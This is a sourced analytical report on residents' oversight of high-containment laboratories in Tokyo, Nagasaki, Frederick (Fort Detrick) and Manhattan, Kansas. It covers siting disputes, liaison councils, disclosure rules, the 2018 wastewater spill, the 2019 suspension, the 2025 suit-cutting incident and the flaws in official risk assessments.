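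The city also asked the government to choose a new site promptly, because some residents worry about the viruses stored there. The panel's 2020 criteria make that difficult. The panel wanted the new laboratory to be about as close as the present one, or closer, to the ministry and to the central Tokyo hospital that would treat infected staff. It also wanted universities and companies nearby and easy access by bullet train and air. It would accept a site near a built-up area, preferably with open space around it. A site that met these criteria would probably be in another part of greater Tokyo, where the laboratory would have new neighbours. The panel expected planning, construction and approval to take at least five to seven years, and cited Boston as a warning that local opposition can obstruct a laboratory even after it is built.

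The city is also bargaining for money. The mayor's letter asks the government to continue its subsidies for evacuation shelters and roads near the laboratory, and to extend them to the whole city, citing what COVID-19 showed about crowded shelters. A city that hopes for such grants has a reason to keep stating its concerns, whatever the real risk.

### What the delay cost and what it spared

The delay hampered Japan's researchers. They could not infect animals with level-4 viruses in Japan, and the ministry complained that a Japanese company's candidate drug for Ebola had to be studied abroad. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, foreign laboratories also became less willing to let Japanese scientists train with these viruses. JIHS now calls the shortage of level-4 staff urgent, and having too few practised workers is itself a safety problem.

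The danger to patients was smaller than the campaign for opening suggested. According to the ministry, staff in the level-3 rooms at Musashimurayama could already test suspected Ebola cases, though they could not do the tests that require live virus. Much of the harm to research has continued since 2015 because of the limits the city won. The panel found no comparable national institute in the G7 whose level-4 laboratory did only testing.

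Residents avoided a small risk in the 38 years before the viruses arrived. At the Boston assessment's most pessimistic rate for Ebola, one secondary infection in 550 years, the chance of at least one in that period would have been about 7 percent. The real risk was probably lower, because the Japanese laboratory is small and its staff handle viruses in sealed cabinets, which confine contamination to a smaller space. SCMP, however, described full-body suits.

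Meanwhile the level-3 work continued. According to SCMP, the building's status allowed work with the MERS coronavirus and tuberculosis bacteria, which spread through the air. The opposition therefore kept out viruses that spread poorly between people but had no effect on agents that may be more dangerous to a city. The proposed ban in Boston would have had the same result.

### Nagasaki's proposal

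Nagasaki University began discussing a level-4 laboratory in 2010 because the one in Musashimurayama could not do research. The education ministry's science council listed the project among its priorities in 2014. The site was the Sakamoto campus, which houses the medical school and the university hospital in a residential part of the city.

Nagasaki University's *有識者会議における質問および提案に対する説明資料* (2015) answers an expert panel's questions, including why anyone would choose a built-up area, whether that went against WHO guidance, and whether a diagnostic laboratory belonged beside the specialised hospitals of Chiba, Tokyo and Osaka instead. Residents raised similar points the next year, asking about the distance to the nearest homes, the other sites the university had considered and the case for putting the laboratory in the Tokyo or Osaka region (Nagasaki University, 2016).

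Nagasaki University answers that many level-4 laboratories abroad are in cities. Its campus has police, firefighters, good roads and reliable power nearby, about 150 infectious disease specialists, and the only hospital beds in the prefecture for patients with diseases such as Ebola. These are sound reasons to build near a large hospital, but they do not show that this campus is safer than a less crowded site. The regional objection is a good argument against the plan to test patients, since most travellers with such a disease would probably land elsewhere, but a much weaker one against research, which was the main purpose.

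### The bargain of November 2016

On 17 November 2016 the national government decided to support the project. The Japan Times reported that ministers were ready to offer safety measures if the local authorities backed the plan. Five days later the governor of Nagasaki Prefecture and the mayor of the city announced they would cooperate, despite residents' worries. Mayor Tomihisa Taue called a laboratory that saves lives "suitable for Nagasaki as a peace city", according to The Japan Times.

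The government mostly offered money and supervision. It made the laboratory a national project and subsidised it through the Japan Agency for Medical Research and Development (AMED). AMED's *BSL4 Facility of Nagasaki University* (2021) adds that the state will supervise and instruct the university on matters of national concern. In March 2017 the education ministry set up an outside committee to check the safety measures and the university's efforts to gain residents' understanding. Its members included a professor of architecture and the head of a research centre on fungal diseases, according to Nagasaki City's *令和2年2月市議会教育厚生委員会資料* (2020), papers for a city council committee.

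Many neighbours felt that the mayor had accepted the laboratory without their consent. In June 2018 about a dozen leaders of neighbourhood associations, who had been asking for an end to the plan since 2015, petitioned the city council. In the petition, Nagasaki City Council's *陳情第5号* (2018), they said they distrusted the mayor for accepting the laboratory without establishing that residents agreed. They demanded that construction not start until at least 60 percent of neighbours and citizens had agreed, according to the petition's title in the committee papers, Nagasaki City's *平成30年6月市議会教育厚生委員会資料* (2018). Nagasaki City records that at a meeting that July a member of the liaison council called for majority agreement and asked how the government had judged that residents agreed.

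The question was fair, since a mayor's approval and a few briefings cannot measure public opinion. But a 60 percent vote in favour would have shown only that people accepted the laboratory, and would not have affected its safety. By May 2019 the university was reporting progress at the construction site.

An applicant used freedom of information law to examine the university's record with the pathogens it already held, which bore more directly on safety. The request covered several years of equipment checks, lists of stored pathogens and a survey of the university's level-2 and level-3 rooms. The university withheld parts of the lists and the survey, and said that it did not have the original notes behind the equipment checks. In December 2017 a government review board upheld the university on every point (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *答申書*, 2017). There may be good security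 reasons to hide where pathogens are, but the decision left outsiders with only part of the evidence about the university's existing laboratories. Boston's tularemia cases showed how much an institution's ordinary laboratories can reveal about its management. Nagasaki's opponents do not appear to have won anything in court comparable to the Massachusetts ruling of 2007.

### The liaison council

The main channel for residents is a liaison council that the university set up with the prefecture and the city in April 2016. It first met on 12 May 2016, six months before the governor and the mayor gave their support. The university counts 54 meetings up to 4 February 2026. The original council held 44 of them, on the plans and the construction. A successor has held the other ten since July 2023, on the running of the laboratory. There were ten meetings in 2018, when the university was discussing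 the design and the risks, and four in 2025.

Nagasaki University's *安全確保の方策等に関する検討状況について* (2026), a progress report for a national committee, gives the membership in February 2026:

| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| Heads of neighbourhood associations | 6 |
| Other residents, who first joined through open recruitment | 2 |
| Experts: an infection control specialist, a prefectural medical association director and a lawyer | 3 |
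| Officials from the prefecture, the city and the fire service | 5 |
| University staff, including the chair | 5 |

Residents hold eight of the council's 21 seats, and two more seats for neighbourhood associations are empty. The infection control specialist works at the university's hospital, and the chair, Hiroyuki Moriuchi, directs the centre that runs the laboratory. The council can question and advise, but it has no power of approval. Boston's Biosafety Committee, by contrast, reviews each level-4 project before it starts.

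Even so, some of the questions were expert ones. Nagasaki University (2020) published the written questions that three resident members sent for a meeting in February 2020, along with answers. One member had watched a training video about putting on the suits and leaving the laboratory, and asked to see what staff would do when a centrifuge failed or someone dropped a container. NIH's analysts had chosen a broken centrifuge tube as one of the main accidents in their analysis for Boston. The same member noted that the law requires laboratory operators to take emergency measures in a disaster, with up to a year in prison for those who fail to do so, and asked how the university taught staff to take these measures before running away.

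Members also pressed for rehearsals. In October 2024 one told a meeting that tabletop exercises were not enough, according to Nagasaki City. In January 2025 the university met the police to plan an intruder drill, though they had begun talks about thefts a few days before the October meeting. In February a police officer played an intruder causing a disturbance at the fence, and in May firefighters practised at the building. Members also suggested regular checks on researchers' mental health and a helpline for staff under stress, observing that money worries had led to past corporate scandals.

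### Five measures the university credits to residents

In July 2026 Nagasaki University gave the council a summary of five safety measures that it attributes to residents' demands. The university has an interest in looking responsive, but the summary lists the meetings at which each request came up, in most cases years before the measure was introduced.

| Measure | What the university or the city did | Main effect |
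|---|---|---|
| Risk-based safety rules | The university assessed 169 risks and wrote rules to deal with them, in force since May 2024 | Lowers the chance of harm |
| Disclosure of experiments | The university must publish what staff did at level 4 and whether anything went wrong | Builds trust |
| Outdoor loudspeakers | The university put speakers on the roof, facing four directions | Limits harm |
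| No military research | The president issued a declaration in October 2023 | Builds trust |
| A place in the city's disaster plan | The city added a separate section on the laboratory in 2025 | Limits harm |

**Safety rules.** The 169 risks fall into five groups: contamination outside the level-4 rooms, infection of staff, theft or loss of pathogens, other injuries to staff, and breaches of the law. The university drafted responses and discussed them with the council from 2017. The resulting rules require health and reliability checks on staff, regular drills, internal audits, an independent safety department and penalties for violations. The university told the council that it worried most about human error, so the rules are right to focus on staff conduct and oversight.

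Japanese law would have required safety rules anyway, but the residents made the university explain the risks one by one and add to the legal minimum. The summary lists the 169 risks the university considered but, unlike NIH's report on Boston, gives no frequencies for them, so readers cannot tell which matter most.

**Disclosure.** Nagasaki residents knew that NIID reported on its work in Musashimurayama and asked for the same. The rules now require the university's president to publish the month and nature of work with the most dangerous viruses, the number of workers and their hours, and any abnormality. The university will also name the viruses, with exceptions for security and intellectual property. The hours, which Boston University's reports omit, are the most useful part because they will let anyone calculate how often gloves tear per hour of work, provided that staff report their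 mishaps. Disclosure may also lower the chance of harm if a rising rate leads someone to act.

**Loudspeakers** were another idea from Musashimurayama. In October 2025 the university played a test message three times, each time louder, and listeners at three points around the campus could all hear the third. Resident members replied that they could not hear it inside their homes. They asked for decibel measurements, a siren, and help from the city's loudspeaker vans. Even a perfect system would do little against the most likely accident, in which a worker is infected without knowing it and goes home. But it would help after a fire, an earthquake or a theft, when neighbours need to know whether to stay indoors.

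**Military research.** Members said that a laboratory in Nagasaki, of all cities, must not serve the military. The university already barred joint research that contributes to military ends, and the president's declaration applies that rule to the laboratory and promises that reviewers will check proposals against it. A later president could probably change this university policy more easily than Boston could change its city regulation against classified research. The policy has little bearing on the risk of accidents.

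Members told the city that the laboratory should not open if the city and the university could not work together in an accident. They asked for the disaster plan to cover the laboratory in a separate section instead of a few lines among the other hazards. The city wrote a section that sets out what the university, police, fire service and health authorities must do before and after an accident. One resident member, who had long asked the city to keep a proper watch on the university, welcomed that part of the plan.

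Only one of the five directly lowers the chance that a virus gets out. This is partly because residents had no part in designing the laboratory and asked for things they could judge, such as warnings and information. It also shows that they worried about whether anyone would tell them about an accident, as well as about the chance of one.

### The steps still left

The university received the finished building in July 2021. On 24 January 2025 the health minister designated it as a place that may hold the most dangerous viruses. This was the third of four steps, and none of these viruses has arrived yet. In 2016 The Japan Times reported that research was expected to start in fiscal 2020, so the project is more than five years late.

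Staff are practising with viruses that the university describes as low-risk. The first three arrived in November 2024: Hazara virus, which is not known to infect people, a vaccine strain of Junín virus, and a common laboratory strain of influenza. Researchers have worked in suits with these viruses, then with rodents, and most recently with monkeys. The university planned to add three more viruses in the 2026 financial year. Each researcher must complete at least 40 sessions and 100 hours of training and then pass an examination, according to Nagasaki City's council papers, *令和3年2月市議会教育厚生委員会資料* (2021). At that time, the university hoped to have 12 to 15 qualified researchers by the opening.

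Nagasaki University's *第10回地域連絡協議会での報告と主な意見* (2026), a report on the February meeting, describes a drill in which one of two researchers collapses. The other calls the control room, drags the patient into an adjoining room on a blanket with handles and shuts the airtight door. The drill ended there, and the university had not yet worked out how to bring the patient safely out of that room. A resident asked what would happen if one partner panicked and became violent. Another member wondered whether staff would concentrate better if they trained with level-3 viruses, which would make the training more realistic and more dangerous.

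Before it can start work with the viruses, the university has to agree a supply with an institution that holds them and arrange a specialised carrier. It also needs the health minister's permission to import the viruses or to receive them from within Japan. The university gives no date and says it cannot announce the timing or the viruses in advance. Residents will therefore not be told before a delivery, although they should hear about the experiments afterwards.

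### What residents now say of the council

The published summaries of the four meetings from March 2025 to February 2026 contain no demand to abandon the laboratory. Members ask for better drills, clearer warnings and healthier staff. But the university wrote those summaries, and most of the neighbourhood leaders who signed the 2018 petition had never sat on the council. People who reject the laboratory outright have little reason to join discussions of its safety measures.

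Complaints about the council itself are mostly about how many residents it reaches. In late 2020 a member pointed out that the newsletter on its discussions, sent to 3,500 nearby households, had not arrived at the member's own home. The university promised to check the delivery company's maps, and it now puts the figure at about 4,000 households.

The sharpest comment at the November 2025 meeting came from a resident member who had raised a problem with the university hospital, got no reply and so brought it to the council, according to the minutes (Nagasaki University, 2026). The member said that nothing discussed there could work without trust between the university and its neighbours, but also thought that contact had become a little easier and credited the staff with the absence of any serious accident. Moriuchi agreed that trust mattered and invited members to raise any other concerns.

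## Frederick, Maryland: local concern and containment failures at Fort Detrick

Scientists at Fort Detrick, an Army base, have worked with dangerous pathogens since the 1940s. The city of Frederick, with about 80,000 people, surrounds the base. The base housed the American biological weapons programme until 1969. Its best-known laboratory today is the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID), where staff work in level-3 and level-4 rooms to develop vaccines and treatments for troops.

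The early work was dangerous for staff. The National Research Council's *Comparative Evaluation of Procedures and Regulations for Biocontainment Facilities* (2010) lists 128 laboratory infections in the 1940s and 205 in the 1950s. The Army counted five infections between 1989 and 2002, all with level-3 agents. The council found no reports of an infection in the surrounding community.

### The expansion and its critics

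After 2001 the government expanded biodefence research at Fort Detrick, and Congress required several agencies to share a campus there. The Army planned a large new building for USAMRIID, finished the environmental impact report in December 2006 and approved its own project two months later.

Some people in Frederick wanted no containment research in the city, some wanted it moved to an unpopulated area, and others supported the Army. The critics included elected officials, the editors of the daily newspaper and dozens of residents who spoke at hearings. They feared that infected staff would take unusual diseases home, that the laboratory kept poor track of its pathogens and that an insider might remove some.

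The National Research Council's *Communications and Cooperation with the Public* (2010) describes neighbours' local reasons for distrust. Army pollution had contaminated private wells near the base, and neighbours thought the response was slow. Some suspected that biodefence was weapons research under another name. Several years after the anthrax letters of 2001, the FBI concluded that someone at USAMRIID had sent them. By then the Army had published its impact report, which did not analyse the threat from insiders.

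At a public meeting held by the county commissioners in November 2007, one speaker compared the Army's brief account of a researcher who caught glanders, a bacterial disease, in 2000 with the much fuller accounts in medical journals. The speaker asked why anyone should trust the Army's estimates of future accidents if it played down a known one. The journal articles also showed that the laboratory studied its own failures carefully, but the Army had left this evidence, its best, out of the document that residents would read.

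The county could not stop the project, because the base is subject to federal law and not necessarily to local rules. But Congress responded to residents' doubts by ordering the Defense Department to pay for an independent review by the National Research Council.

### The NRC's two verdicts in 2010

In the Army's main worst-case scenario, a worker forgot the rubber seals on all six tubes in a centrifuge, the contents leaked into the room as a mist, and the exhaust filters failed at the same time. The analysts modelled this scenario with the bacterium that causes Q fever and with Ebola virus. They found insignificant concentrations at ground level beyond 300 metres, the shortest distance to the fence.

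The committee could not reproduce this result. According to the National Research Council's *Review of the USAMRIID Environmental Impact Statement* (2010), the Army had not published its inputs and had used software that outsiders could not inspect. The committee's own calculations gave significantly higher doses. It also thought the accident scenario was too far-fetched to be useful, because it knew of no American laboratory where so many safeguards had failed at once.

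The Army's choice of agents repeated the fault that the NRC had found in NIH's 2007 draft for Boston, since neither Q fever nor Ebola spreads easily between people. The Army had not modelled an infected worker passing a disease to family or neighbours, although residents had asked about this. The committee agreed that very few of the laboratory's agents spread easily, but noted that standard epidemic models need little data. It also criticised the Army for not comparing any other location. Congress had chosen the site, so a comparison could not have moved the building, but it might have shown which precautions the site needed.

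The Army had described the equipment for treating the laboratory's waste water but had not assessed how reliably it worked or how well staff maintained it. This criticism got little attention compared with the others.

The committee nevertheless had "a high degree of confidence" in the protection of workers and the public, according to the National Academies' summary. It did not ask the Army to redo the analysis, partly because construction had begun. The Army's medical research command (USAMRDC) reported both findings, with the favourable one first, in *Panel Expresses Confidence in USAMRIID Biosurety Program*.

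The two verdicts are compatible, but the favourable one rested largely on written rules, plans and conversations with staff. The committee checked 15 operating procedures and found that they met or exceeded national standards. Reading such documents doesn't show whether old machinery still works. The committee was also expressing confidence in the new building, where waste would be steam-treated in or beside the laboratories instead of at a distant central plant.

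The residents' campaign affected later planning. When the Army proposed another laboratory at the base, a $600 million centre for testing medical countermeasures, it asked the National Research Council to check its method for assessing the risks beforehand. *Review of Risk Assessment Work Plan* was the Council's second report for that review.

### The citizens' advisory committee

The NRC also recommended an advisory community board that would meet regularly. The Army would have to answer each of the board's suggestions and agree with it on which accidents to announce and when. The city, the county and Fort Detrick created the Containment Laboratory Community Advisory Committee in late September 2010 (Eckstein, 2011, *Containment laboratory committee weighs public opinion*). It had seven voting members. Elected officials gave the laboratories one non-voting seat (The Frederick News-Post,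 *County, city to establish lab advisory board*).

Officials had planned quarterly meetings, but by 2012 the committee met monthly at City Hall, and local television showed the sessions (Frederick County's *Containment Lab Community Advisory Committee* (2012)). Its chairwoman, Beth Willis, praised the laboratories' communication after the first year. She also said that the committee should not get into "nitty-gritty issues about how to run laboratories", according to WTOP's *Local research lab watchdog group marks one year* (2011).

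Frederick's committee therefore had much less power than Boston's health commission, which can inspect a laboratory and close it. The committee could ask questions and pass on answers, but its members had no independent way to find a problem that the laboratories did not mention.

The Containment Laboratory Community Advisory Committee later struggled to keep going. An agenda it issued after July 2022 lists three resignations and a discussion of "potential meetings with Fort Detrick leadership". The members also still had to discuss the annual reports they owed the city for 2019 to 2021. Federal inspectors had stopped the Army laboratory's most dangerous work in 2019. The city then filled four committee seats, for terms ending between 2024 and 2026 (City of Frederick, 2023).

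### The flood of May 2018

The Army laboratory relied on two steps to make its wastewater safe. Staff first treated potentially infectious liquids with bleach or other chemicals, and then a central plant heated the water before discharging it to the Monocacy River. The plant dated from 1953, and the laboratory kept using it because its replacement, which had cost more than $30 million, failed beyond repair in 2016.

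The journalist Alison Young, drawing on public records, reports in *Did a Military Lab Spill Anthrax Into Public Waterways?* that the tops of the plant's basement tanks had been leaking for some time, and workers tried to keep each tank only half full. On 17 May 2018, after severe storms, staff found the basement filling with water, which rose to four to five feet. Pumps forced the floodwater into the tanks, and untreated laboratory waste ran out through the cracks.

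CDC inspectors came on 21 and 22 May and allowed some research to resume. Emails the CDC later released confirm the visit and show that the agency had asked the laboratory to assess whether anyone at the plant could have been exposed. Staff then pumped waste into outdoor tanks to make room for more rain, but someone had disabled the tanks' automatic shut-off. On 25 May one of the tanks sprayed an estimated 2,000 to 3,000 gallons over its containment wall, close to a storm drain that empties into Carroll Creek, which runs through the centre of Frederick.

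An employee of the National Cancer Institute, which has a building nearby, saw the spray and reported it. Workers checked at noon and again at two o'clock, saw no leak and did nothing. On 30 May the employee sent photographs to the base's safety manager. Another day passed before anyone told the state and local authorities.

The laboratory had been working with 16 organisms, including Ebola virus and anthrax. It tested for them about a week after the spill, when rain had fallen, and found none. After months of questions from Young, officials disclosed that they had taken five swabs. If one spot in ten had still carried detectable bacteria, five randomly placed swabs would all have missed those spots 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). The Army's better argument was that staff had already disinfected the water. But it checked the disinfectant in the drains only after the spill, in rooms where no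 work was going on.

Young thought the risk of infection was probably low because the floodwater would have diluted any surviving organisms. That is reasonable, and nobody reported an illness. But several safeguards had failed together: the new plant was out of use, the old tanks leaked, the shut-off was disabled, and the workers sent to look missed the spill. In 2010 the NRC committee had regarded such a combination as unrealistic for a centrifuge accident, but the analysts had not looked for it in the tank system, where it occurred.

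CDC's annual inspections had not detected the plant's condition either. Samuel Edwin, the official in charge of them, had overseen the Army laboratory's compliance with federal rules until about two years before the flood. Edwin told Young that he knew of no leaks or corrosion while he worked there. CDC later set up a task force and a new policy on wastewater systems.

### The suspension of 2019

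Without the steam plant, the laboratory switched to chemical treatment and had to change many of its procedures. The CDC emails show inspectors arranging follow-up visits for September 2018 and March 2019, partly to check these changes. After another inspection in June 2019, the agency suspended the laboratory's registration to work with the most dangerous pathogens. In Army Times' *The CDC shut down an Army lab that's working on an Ebola vaccine* (2019), an Army spokeswoman said the suspension began on 18 July, and the CDC confirmed it.

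The Army blamed the waste-water system, but inspectors had also found other failures. Maryland Matters reports that some staff did not follow local procedures and had missed their regular retraining. Roll Call's *Partial safety ban lifted at Army bio lab, lawmakers say* (2020) gives more detail from the CDC's report. A researcher had propped open the door of a room that was supposed to stay sealed while colleagues moved a large amount of biohazardous waste, which might have exposed unprotected people nearby. Staff had not properly recorded pathogen stocks, and rooms that should have been airtight had cracks in their ceilings and around equipment.

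Frederick's residents learned of the suspension from their newspaper on 2 August, 15 days after it began. According to Williams's *CDC Shuts Down Army Lab’s Disease Research*, the laboratory's spokesperson said no pathogens had been found outside authorised areas. Military Times' *Senator asking questions about Army lab shutdown* (2019) reports that Maryland's Senator Chris Van Hollen also found out from the press and complained to the Army that it should have told him.

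CDC let the most dangerous work restart case by case in November 2019 and fully lifted the suspension in March 2020. By then the laboratory was helping to develop vaccines and tests for COVID-19. The state's members of Congress, whom residents had turned to for outside scrutiny in 2008, had lobbied for it to reopen.

### The cut suit and the halt of 2025

The same base has a second level-4 laboratory, NIAID's Integrated Research Facility, where scientists use medical imaging to study infected animals. On 29 April 2025 the health department stopped all experiments there. According to Baltimore Fishbowl, NIH said only that problems with contract staff had "compromised the facility's safety culture".

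On 7 May, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said operations had been halted because a contractor had deliberately cut a hole in a colleague's protective suit during a personal dispute. Attkisson (2025), in *NIH Halts Operations at US Biolab After Shocking Sabotage Incident*, reports his statement that the news took weeks to reach the director's office. The letter from Sen. Chris Van Hollen's office (2026) dates the incident to 10 March, 50 days before the halt.

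Other details are less certain. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the Senate that the FBI was investigating and that the contractor might have been exposed to Ebola. No illness has been publicly reported. *HHS halts work at high-risk infectious disease lab following repeated safety violations* (Schemmel, 2025) quotes an unnamed source who described repeated safety incidents over several years. The DisInformation Chronicle, a newsletter critical of NIH, reports that Jeffery Taubenberger, NIAID's new acting director, uncovered the violations on his first day in the job. If so, they came to light through a change of management rather than the normal reporting system.

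City and county officials said nobody in the federal government had told them about the halt or the reason for it. A county spokesperson checked with the heads of the departments most likely to know, and none had heard anything.

Van Hollen and two other members of Congress wrote to Kennedy and Bhattacharya again on 18 March 2026. They understood that the halt was over, but they did not know when it had ended or what the FBI had found. They asked whether any safety rules had changed, what had happened to the laboratory's 168 staff and whether anyone had told the community. That month, the local radio station WFMD described the laboratory as largely inactive.

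NIAID has also moved the laboratory to a different division, and its priorities are changing. Scientific American's *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'* reports that staff were told to drop that phrase. The laboratory's future may therefore depend more on federal research policy than on the suit incident or local opinion.

### Had residents warned of these weaknesses?

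| Failure | Related local warning before it happened | Who found it | When outsiders heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste-water spill, 2018 | None about the treatment plant; complaints about polluted wells | An employee of the National Cancer Institute | State and local authorities, about six days later |
| Lapses at the Army laboratory, 2019 | Poor tracking of pathogens | CDC inspectors | The public, 15 days after the suspension |
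| Cut suit at the NIH laboratory, 2025 | Malicious insiders | NIAID's acting director, reportedly | The public, seven weeks after the incident |

Local concern only partly matched the containment failures. Nobody outside the base seems to have warned about the steam plant, and residents could hardly have known that its tanks leaked. The NRC committee came closest to a warning when it noticed that the Army had not examined the reliability of waste treatment, but it did not recommend inspecting the old plant.

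The residents were right about poor pathogen records, although they were partly repeating reports of earlier lapses. Their concern was still useful, since a laboratory that has lost track of its stocks once may do so again. Their fear of insiders fits the cut suit less closely. They had worried mainly about Army staff stealing or releasing a pathogen, whereas this contractor worked for NIH and endangered a colleague. The residents' concerns also covered accidents, infections, bad records and disloyal staff, which include most things that go wrong in any laboratory, so some were likely to prove right even if the critics had no special insight.

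The residents' most accurate prediction was about openness. In 2010 the NRC committee wrote that their concerns were essentially about whether the Army would act promptly and openly after a safety breach, and it advised the Army to announce incidents promptly. In 2018 officials took six days to alert local authorities, in 2019 residents and a senator learned of the suspension from a newspaper, and in 2025 NIH told neither the city nor the county. The advisory committee existed throughout, but there is no sign that it heard first on any of these occasions.

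No one has reported an infection outside the base from any of the three episodes. An outbreak would have been hard to miss, but a single case could have gone unnoticed. In 2010 the NRC committee found only a few doctors in the area who regularly advised on infectious diseases, and it believed that none had much training in the diseases studied at Fort Detrick. It also knew of two USAMRIID workers who, since 2000, had fallen ill, gone to outside doctors and apparently not mentioned where they worked.

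## Manhattan, Kansas: a laboratory the town wanted and reviewers warned about

While residents of Boston were suing to keep out a level-4 laboratory, other American towns were competing to get one. The winner was Manhattan, Kansas, a university town of about 50,000 people. The National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility, a federal laboratory for livestock diseases, opened there in 2023. It replaces the Plum Island Animal Disease Center, off Long Island, New York, where government scientists have worked since 1954. Kansas politicians and Kansas State University pressed for the laboratory, and the most serious warnings about it came from expert reviewers in Washington.

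### The contest

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had taken over Plum Island in 2003 and thought the centre there was nearing the end of its useful life. It also wanted university researchers within commuting distance, which the island could not offer. In January 2006 it invited site proposals, and it received 29 by the end of March. *Biological Research* (2009), a review by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the four selection criteria: nearby research, the local workforce, the ease of building and operating on the site, and "community acceptance". Officials cut the list to 18 and then to five, and later added Plum Island.

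The place chosen for the laboratory could expect several hundred permanent jobs, a large construction project and a federal research programme next to its university. Kansas also offered money, and eventually paid about a quarter of the $1.25 billion cost.

DHS measured community acceptance by letters of support from state and local governments, farm producers' groups, industry and universities. The score therefore reflected the views of organisations, and residents could influence it mainly by persuading one of them. Residents could also comment in the summer of 2008, when DHS held 13 public meetings on its draft environmental impact report and sorted the responses into more than 5,000 comments. People asked whether the government could run the laboratory safely and what a tornado would do to it. Some worried that an infected mosquito might escape and establish Rift Valley fever in the United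 States, or that even a suspected release would damage the livestock trade.

Opposition seems to have mattered most in Butner, North Carolina, where DHS scored community acceptance as "no". Butner was the only one of the six sites with full marks for both workforce and research, so the low score probably hurt it. DHS also failed the site on land, construction and operation, so community acceptance was not the only reason Butner lost. Kansas had its own opponents, including a group called No NBAF in Kansas, after the laboratory's initials, but they were too few to stop DHS from marking Manhattan's community acceptance as "yes".

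### Why cattle matter more than people

Plum Island's main subject was foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely infects people and does not threaten public health. It spreads among cattle, pigs, sheep and other cloven-hoofed animals faster than any other known animal disease. Nearly every exposed animal catches it, and about ten virus particles are enough to infect one. Most adult animals recover, but they lose weight and give less milk. Other countries stop buying livestock products from the affected country, and governments usually slaughter infected herds and any others that may have caught the virus. Britain killed more than 6 million animals in the 2001 outbreak. A smaller British outbreak in 2007 began when the virus escaped from a laboratory site.

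The United States has had no outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease since 1929. From 1937 federal law kept research on the live virus off the mainland, though the agriculture secretary could make an exception. In 2008 Congress told the secretary to allow this research at the laboratory that would replace Plum Island.

A crowded district adds little danger with foot-and-mouth disease, because residents cannot start an outbreak among themselves. GAO made this point about Canada's laboratory in downtown Winnipeg, which probably has no susceptible animals in its immediate neighbourhood. The Manhattan site, however, has a great many nearby. According to the National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks* (2010), it is next to the university's veterinary clinics, where large numbers of sick animals come and go. Ranches, feedlots and sales barns, where farmers auction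 cattle, lie within a few miles. Trucks carry the animals to other states, so an infection near the laboratory could reach distant herds before anyone noticed the first case.

Scharzenberger, Humphreys and colleagues explain in *Epidemiologic consequences of preclinical transmission of foot-and-mouth disease virus in cattle* that the virus can spread before an infected animal shows signs. Workers can also carry it out in their noses or on their clothes without falling ill. Laboratories therefore usually impose a five-to-seven-day quarantine on anyone who has been in a room with the virus.

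Other work would put people at risk. The building has level-4 rooms for large animals, where scientists could study the Nipah and Hendra viruses, which can kill humans. In Boston the sponsors could point to a hospital beside the laboratory. The NRC committee wrote that Manhattan had no clinical isolation facilities or doctors experienced with such infections nearby, and that this could lead to deaths.

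### Six sites that came out nearly equal

DHS chose Manhattan in January 2009, after concluding that the sites differed little in risk. GAO's review compiles the scores and estimates DHS had at the time. The last column gives the average cost of a simulated outbreak starting on one farm near each site.

| Site | DHS's rank | Safety risk | Community acceptance | Livestock per square kilometre | Cost of an outbreak |
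|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, Kansas | 1 | Moderate | Yes | 20–50 | $4.2 billion |
| San Antonio, Texas | 2 | Moderate | Yes | 10–30 | $4.1 billion |
| Athens, Georgia | 3 | Moderate | Partly | 20–30 | $3.3 billion |
| Flora, Mississippi | 4 (tied) | Moderate | Yes | 10–20 | $3.4 billion |
| Butner, North Carolina | 4 (tied) | Moderate | No | 0–30 | $3.5 billion |
| Plum Island, New York | 4 (tied) | Low | No | 0 | $2.8 billion |

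DHS ranked Manhattan first, although it had the most livestock nearby and an outbreak there was expected to cost the most. Plum Island, the only site rated low-risk, tied for last. DHS reasoned that modern containment made a release very unlikely at any site, so it could choose on other grounds. GAO replied that Plum Island offered an extra margin of safety and that DHS had let factors such as community acceptance outweigh it. GAO accepted that this was a judgement but said DHS should have stated and justified it openly.

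The auditors also found that the comparison could hardly have shown a difference between the sites. DHS's contractors estimated how far an escaped virus would travel using a model that the nuclear industry had developed for radioactive particles and nobody had validated for this virus. It gave the same concentration one kilometre downwind in Kansas and on Plum Island, 1,350 particles per cubic metre. The weather data for Plum Island came from a station 58 miles away. More importantly, the analysts did not model what would happen after the first animal caught the disease, which is where a site among cattle ranches differs most from an island without any. NIH had made a similar mistake in its 2007 draft for Boston, when it chose viruses that spread too poorly for population density to matter.

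The economic estimates came from a separate group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. GAO called the group's analysis quick and limited, and the group acknowledged its significant limitations. In July 2008 the group proposed a fuller study with better weather and livestock data, but DHS declined because it lacked precise enough records of livestock locations. GAO concluded that the evidence did not support DHS's claim that the mainland was as safe as Plum Island.

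### The first assessment and the 70 percent

Congress then barred DHS from spending construction money until the department had assessed the risks at the Manhattan site and the NRC had reviewed the assessment. DHS delivered the assessment in June 2010, almost a year and a half after choosing the site. The department concluded that the laboratory posed "extremely low risk" compared with the chance of somebody bringing foot-and-mouth disease in from abroad.

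DHS's contractors had estimated the risk from each escape route separately, without accumulating it over the laboratory's planned life of 50 years. When the NRC committee did so using DHS's own numbers, it found a nearly 70 percent chance that a release would cause an infection outside the laboratory, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. By the return-period formula, that is one such event about every 42 years. The 70 percent figure followed from DHS's numbers, which the committee thought could well be too low. The committee did not present it as its own estimate of the true risk, although people often repeat it that way.

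The committee's reasons were mostly practical. Staff in a large-animal laboratory wash down the pens every day, which throws virus into the air and loads the exhaust filters with dust and dander. DHS's contractors had not considered this, and had also left out the veterinary clinics next door and the movement of staff between university buildings. They had modelled the spread of disease in only seven states and assumed that the authorities could find and slaughter 120 to 720 herds a day, which the committee did not believe. The committee was also seriously concerned that the designers had left out a second set of HEPA filters to save money.

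The comparison with other ways disease could enter the country also had no basis, because DHS had never estimated how likely they were. *Qualitative Risk Analysis for NBAF*, which appeared on the university's website in January 2012, discusses several of them, such as international travel and parcels of goods. Even if one of these is far more likely than an escape, the laboratory still adds to the total risk. The better argument for the laboratory is that its vaccines and tests could reduce the damage from an outbreak that starts elsewhere. The NRC committee agreed that the country needed such a laboratory, but that benefit does not depend on building it in Kansas.

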